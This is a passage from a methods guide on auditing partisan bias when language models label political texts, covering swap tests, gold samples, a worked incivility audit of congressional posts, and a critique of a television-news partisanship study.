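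At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. The two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. When Tam asked the model itself to name each author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time.

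This difference matters for blind coding because a model that predicts the party poorly after the auditor removes the names may still have partisan information that could affect its labels.

Tam also strengthened or removed the partisan component at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts. When the prompt was about a $15 minimum wage, pushing the model left made it write about higher earnings for 41 million workers, and pushing it right made it claim that the policy would cost the average family $1,200 a year. Removing the component did not reliably make the text neutral, so this one direction probably does not contain all of the model's partisan information.

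No one has yet tied this direction to coding errors. Tam examined the text the model generated, not whether the accuracy of its labels differed by party. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) also examines generated text, but extends the method by comparing versions of a model from before and after its training as an assistant. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) comes closer to coding. It uses political information from inside the model to adjust the scores the model gives to possible answers, which improved the labels on a benchmark of political tweets. However, better labels overall do not show that the original errors depended on party.

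A direct test would have the model code a gold sample three times, once normally, once without the partisan component and once without a random component of the same size. If only removing the partisan component brought the two parties' error rates closer together, that would be good evidence that this component contributed to the errors.

### Causes and deciding tests

Several causes can operate at once, so an auditor who finds one should correct it and measure the gap again.

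| Cause | Telltale result | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between the texts | Careful human coders find the same gap, and error rates are similar for both parties on the same topic | Compare error rates by party and topic on a gold sample |
| Constant lean | Scores move towards one side by the same amount on all content | Compare the model with a nonpartisan coder on congruent and incongruent texts |
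| Associations with party names | Labels move towards the named party's usual position | Run a swap test on issues where the parties' positions are reversed |
| Adaptation to the asker | The gap changes with the asker's stated politics | Code the same texts for a Democratic, a Republican and an unnamed asker |
| Reliance on label names | The gap shrinks when codes replace the names | Keep the definitions and replace the label names with neutral codes |
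| Uneven refusals | One party's texts have more missing labels | Compare refusal rates by party, then count all refusals first one way and then the other |
| Selective processing | The shift relative to a comparison coder differs between congruent and incongruent texts, even after the other causes are corrected | Have coders from opposite sides and a nonpartisan coder label the same texts, and calculate the interaction |

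## Running a bias audit for a coding project

Suppose a research team has collected 50,000 posts by candidates for the US Congress, 25,000 from each party, and wants a language model to label each one civil or uncivil. The team wants to know which party's candidates are less civil, and by how much. The steps for auditing this project suit any comparison between parties.

### Setting the rules before seeing any labels

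Incivility lies in the wording, so the team writes a codebook that covers only stated meaning and defines fair coding as giving a post the same label whoever wrote it. A model can meet that standard and still detect more of one party's insults than the other's, so the team also sets a limit on errors. It defines the false gap as the party gap in the model's labels minus the party gap in human labels for the same posts. It tolerates a false gap of at most 3 percentage points, because it would report a real gap of 5 points as important, and a false gap of 3 could not by itself make a 5-point gap appear.

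The model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the false gap lies between −3 and 3. It isn't enough for the interval to include zero, because almost any model would pass that test on a small enough sample.

Fang and colleagues also advise researchers to set a target in advance, based on the planned analysis, so they know when to stop revising the prompt. Their target is agreement between the model and the gold labels. The false gap is a better target for comparing parties, because agreement can be high even when the errors favour one side.

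The team also writes down its main model, its main prompt and what it will do after each possible result. Otherwise it may accept a gap that suits its hypothesis and investigate only a gap that doesn't.

### Drawing the gold sample in two parts

The team draws 1,500 posts at random from each party. It uses 500 per party to find and fix faults, and keeps the other 1,000 per party for a single final test, so that fixes tailored to the first set don't inflate the result.

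Pairs of coders, one Democrat and one Republican, label the first part independently, without seeing the author's name or the model's labels. At a minute per post, this takes about 33 hours. The final 2,000 posts take another 67 hours, and the coders start them only after the codebook is settled, because changing a definition would make those labels useless. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting even earlier, by applying the codebook by hand to a small random sample and clarifying the rules that cause trouble.

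### Finding and repairing the faults

Hiding names takes work and can damage a post, so the team first checks whether it is necessary. It runs a swap test on 1,000 other posts, which need no human labels. The model labels 41 of them uncivil only under a Republican name and 15 only under a Democratic name, a net shift of 2.6 percentage points against Republicans.

The team then compares the model's labels with the human labels for each party. The table shows this comparison for the posts as collected, the same posts without names, and the final test.

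| Run | Democratic posts: hit rate / false alarm rate | Republican posts: hit rate / false alarm rate | Model's gap | Human gap | False gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names shown, first codebook, 500 posts per party | 85% / 5.0% | 90% / 11.1% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 (1.3 to 8.7) |
| Names hidden, first codebook, 500 posts per party | 84% / 5.5% | 88% / 8.4% | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 (−1.2 to 6.0) |
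| Names hidden, revised codebook, 1,000 posts per party | 87% / 4.3% | 88% / 5.5% | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 (−1.6 to 2.8) |

Hiding the names cuts the false gap from 5.0 to 2.4 points, about as much as expected from the swap test. The result is still inconclusive because the interval extends well past 3.

The team reads the false alarms to find the rest of the problem. Of the 32 among Republican posts, 15 attack a policy in harsh terms, such as "a criminal waste of your money", without insulting anyone, compared with only 6 of the 22 among Democratic posts. The human coders had treated such posts as civil, but the codebook did not include this rule, so the team adds it: "Harsh words about a policy are civil unless they also insult a person or group."

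Next, the team codes the first 1,000 gold posts with three models from different developers and three wordings of the prompt, which produces 9,000 labels. If the false gap appears with only one model or one wording, the team can switch to another. A gap that persists in all nine combinations points to the codebook, the posts or the human labels, or to a slant that the models share. The team also compares refusal rates by party. If a gap remains, it runs the other tests for causes, such as changing the stated politics of the person asking.

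The coders label the reserved posts only after that, and the team runs its chosen model and prompt on them once. The interval for the false gap is −1.6 to 2.8, so the model passes.

### What to do with the result

Across all 50,000 posts, the model labels 20.4% of Democratic posts and 24.3% of Republican posts uncivil, a gap of 3.9 points. Subtracting the false gap of 0.6 points gives a corrected gap of 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 5.5. The human labels alone would have given a gap of 3.5 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 7.1, so adding the model's labels made the estimate more precise. If the team had trusted the model's first labels, it would have reported a gap of about 9 points.

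Repairing the labels is most valuable when they will be used for more than measuring the party gap. To measure the gap alone, the team could have applied the statistical correction to the original labels. That would also have removed the false gap on average, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points instead of 2.2. But the correction changes the totals without fixing the labels, so anyone who later used them to rank candidates or track incivility by month would still find Republicans less civil than they were.

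Other results would call for other remedies.

| Result | What to do | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false gap is clearly within the limit, and names change few labels | Proceed, and report the corrected gap beside the uncorrected one | Nothing beyond the audit | Someone uses the labels for a comparison that the audit did not cover |
| Labels change with the name | Hide the cues | Software, hand checks and some loss of meaning | The text still reveals its source |
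| Errors cluster on one kind of post that the rules leave open | Rewrite the codebook | Relabelling the affected gold posts, and fresh posts for the final test | Coders disagree about the concept, not the rule |
| A false gap remains, but the study needs only totals | Correct statistically | Often 1,000 or more gold posts per party | The gold labels are slanted, or the corpus has changed |
| Most errors fall on posts that the models label differently | Send those posts to people | About 133 hours for 4,000 posts with two coders each | The models agree on the same mistake |
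| Democratic and Republican coders find opposite gaps, or the model's hit rate is barely above its false alarm rate | Abandon the measure, or replace it with a narrower one | The original question may go unanswered | A narrower measure can raise the same dispute |

Hiding party cues is the remedy most likely to seem successful when it isn't. If the model can still guess the party of 71% of the posts from slogans and opponents' names, the coding is only partly blind. The team can check whether errors follow the guess, for example by comparing civil Democratic posts that the model mistakes for Republican with those it identifies correctly. If the model wrongly labels posts in the first group uncivil more often, the remaining cues may be affecting the labels, although harsh wording could cause both errors. If removing more words would damage the posts, the team should correct the totals statistically,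 which does not require blind coding.

Sending difficult posts to people works only if the team can identify those posts. Nakamura and colleagues suggest looking for posts on which models disagree, but this will miss posts that the models all get wrong in the same way. The team should therefore also send people a random sample of the posts on which the models agree.

A team may still be able to answer its question without the model. If the model can't tell civil posts from uncivil ones, people can code a random sample instead. The 2,000 posts in the final test would be enough for a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If coders from the two parties disagree about which side is less civil, the team can report the two readings separately or count something narrower, such as slurs or threats.

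### When to repeat the audit

A new model or prompt wording requires another swap test and comparison with the gold labels. The team can reuse the human labels, so this takes little work. But if the team tries many versions and keeps the one with the smallest false gap, it needs fresh posts for the final test. A new definition of incivility requires new human labels, and so does a new corpus, because slogans, topics and insults change from one election to the next.

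Fang and colleagues warn that companies may change cloud models without notice and withdraw older versions. The team can detect many such changes by coding the same 500 posts at the start and end of the project. If more labels differ between these two runs than between two runs on the same day, the team should repeat the audit and recode the posts. Running an open-weight model from a saved copy prevents silent updates, although different settings or computing environments can still change some labels.

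### The audit applied to television news

A large study of American television illustrates what these steps can reveal about published work. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) analysed 408,464 episodes from six stations, broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025. They divided the transcripts into 3.5 million segments of about 800 words. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored the segments of 10,000 episodes from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). They then trained a smaller neural network on those scores to rate the rest.

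From 2017 to 2020, the median score averaged 74.9 for Fox News and 34.3 for MSNBC. Over the whole period, more than 90% of Fox episodes scored below 40 or above 60, compared with about 55% of MSNBC episodes. Dutta and colleagues conclude that Fox was more partisan than MSNBC.

Fox was clearly more conservative than MSNBC, because no plausible error could produce a 40-point difference, but the claim that Fox was further from neutral is less certain. In 2017–2020, Fox was 24.9 points from the neutral score of 50 and MSNBC was 15.7 points from it. If every score were 4.6 points too high, the true averages would be 70.3 and 29.7, which are equally far from neutral. An audit therefore has to check where the model places the centre, as well as whether it ranks segments correctly.

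The median scores of ABC, CBS and NBC were neutral, between 49.5 and 50, but they are limited evidence that the centre is in the right place. About three-quarters of the networks' airtime went to crime and to miscellaneous topics, which include weather and sport, and a model can score a weather report at 50 and still misplace the centre for political arguments.

Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge "the language, framing, or viewpoints expressed in the text", so by the study's own rule a station's reputation should not count. The prompt did not name the station, but they do not report removing station, programme or host names from the transcripts, which come from closed captions and may well contain them. GPT-4o could therefore have recognised a programme and scored it partly by reputation. Party names are different, because a coder needs to know which party a segment attacks.

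Dutta and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had memorised its training data. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.92 for segments broadcast up to its knowledge cutoff in October 2023, and at 0.94 for later ones. Memorised transcripts are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement. GPT-4o could still have relied on a programme's reputation, because a model that learned about a programme before the cutoff can apply that knowledge to later episodes.

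To validate GPT-4o's scores, three trained research assistants rated 250 segments on an 11-point scale. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's scores at 0.92. Agreement between GPT-4o and the assistants (a weighted kappa of 0.87) was nearly the same as agreement among the assistants (0.88). GPT-4o's scores also correlated at 0.80 with human labels from an earlier study of media bias.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o can order segments from left to right. But the correlation is probably higher than it would be in a random sample, because Dutta and colleagues chose the segments to cover the whole range of GPT-4o's scores. They sampled the rare extremes about as often as the common middle, and extremes are easier to tell apart. If the scores in the whole corpus had half the spread and the errors stayed the same size, the share of variance explained would fall from 83% to about 32%.

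Dutta and colleagues do not report the assistants' politics, so there is no evidence that the group was politically balanced. They acknowledge that the assistants might share GPT-4o's liberal bias. They also do not break down errors by station, which would be most relevant to comparing Fox with MSNBC.

**Errors by side.** The appendix treats the assistants' majority label as correct and reports how often GPT-4o detected different kinds of partisan rhetoric in the 250 segments.

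| Rhetoric | Hit rate when it favours Republicans | Hit rate when it favours Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the other party's views | 75% | 61% |
| Support for a party's own views | 79% | 62% |
| Blame for the other party | 82% | 76% |

GPT-4o missed more of the rhetoric that favours Democrats in every row. After allowing for false alarms, the assistants found 36% more segments critical of Republican views than GPT-4o did, but only 19% more critical of Democratic views. This could make MSNBC look milder than it was. In the published results, 61.6% of Fox segments criticise Democratic views and 52.5% of MSNBC segments criticise Republican views. Raising those figures by 19% and 36% gives about 73% and 72%, which removes most of the difference between the networks.

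The same adjustment leaves a large difference in support for each station's own side, about 79% for Fox and 54% for MSNBC. These adjusted figures are rough because the 250 segments are few and not a random sample, and the error rates may differ between stations. They still give a reason to correct the station comparison with a proper gold sample. Dutta and colleagues used the human labels to correct a regression relating rhetoric to partisanship scores, and the main relationships held, but they did not apply the correction to the gap between stations.

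### Why five models can agree and still be wrong

Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis of the 10,000 episodes with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.1, all older than the leading models of late 2026. All four reproduced the main findings, including Fox's greater distance from neutral, so the result does not depend on a fault specific to GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout placed episodes slightly further left than GPT-4o did, which would make Fox look closer to neutral, but Fox still came out as more partisan.

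But agreement between models cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose that five models each score every political segment 5 points too conservative. They will agree perfectly, and each will put Fox 5 points too far from neutral and MSNBC 5 points too close. This would add 10 points to the difference between the stations, more than the entire 9.2-point difference in 2017–2020. Averaging the models' scores would cancel their separate errors but not the shared one.

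Models could plausibly make the same errors because they learn from similar text and often lean the same way. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Dutta and colleagues chose models with different reported leanings and cited work that describes Grok as conservative. But a later version, Grok 4.20, agreed most with left-wing parties in Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire, as did the other leading models.

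A model's reported political lean may also be a poor guide to how it codes. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that Llama 4 leans about as far as Grok, but Llama 4 Scout moved scores slightly to the left, while Grok moved them towards both extremes.

A stronger test would have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate segments drawn at random from each station, with the names of stations, programmes and hosts removed. The researchers would then calculate the model's average error for Fox and for MSNBC. If a typical error is about 12 points, as the reported fit suggests, 280 segments per station would be enough to estimate the difference between these averages to within about 2 points. The researchers should also compare the stations using each party's ratings separately, because Democrats and Republicans may put the centre in different places. If both groups find Fox further from neutral,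 that conclusion does not depend on whose centre the study uses.

The researchers can check for bias more cheaply, without human raters, by taking a segment that attacks Republicans and replacing each party and politician with a counterpart from the other side. A model that scores the original at 30 should score the reversed version at about 70. This check works for general praise and blame, but not for arguments about policies that only one party supports.

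### What developers' bias evaluations measure

Developers also test their models for political bias, but they mostly examine answers to users. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic that range from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving personal political opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier models.

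Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, for example for essays supporting each party's health policy. A grading model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives newer results. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate was 2.1%, down from 5.1%.

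These scores are weak evidence of how a model codes texts. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still label 11% of civil Republican posts and 5% of civil Democratic posts uncivil, as in the invented project. The tests change the user's request, while a coding audit keeps a text fixed and changes its source. The tests also contain no gold labels for political texts, so researchers can't use them to calculate hit rates or false alarm rates.

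Even-handedness also means something different in coding. A model should give equally helpful answers to two users who ask for opposing essays, but it should report equal incivility rates for two parties only if they are equally uncivil. A model that balanced its coding results in the same way as its answers might hide a real difference between the parties, although neither company tested for this.

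The overall scores can also hide the direction of a bias. A model that favours the left in one pair and the right in another can get the same score as one that favours the left in both. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses Anthropic's criteria but also calculates a signed difference between the two sides in refusals and hedging. It reports that neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, so a team that codes German posts should audit the model in German.

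Finally, both companies rely on models as graders. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of judgments about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. Some of the models' consistency may come from shared mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that the graders applied the criteria differently, with GPT-5 sometimes accepting a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

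Developers' results can still help a team choose which models to try, especially if the team wants to avoid frequent refusals, but these results cannot replace the swap test or the gold sample.

### What a published study should disclose

- The exact model version, the dates of the runs, the settings, the full prompt and the codebook
- The standard of fairness and the largest tolerable false gap, with the date when the researchers fixed them
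- The cues that the model and the human coders could see, and how often the model could guess the source after the researchers removed names
- The method of drawing the gold sample, its size for each party, and the coders' politics and agreement
- The number of hits, misses, false alarms, correct rejections and refusals for each party
- The number of labels that changed in each direction in the swap test, and the number that changed between identical runs
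- The party gap before and after correction, with results for every model and prompt that the researchers tried
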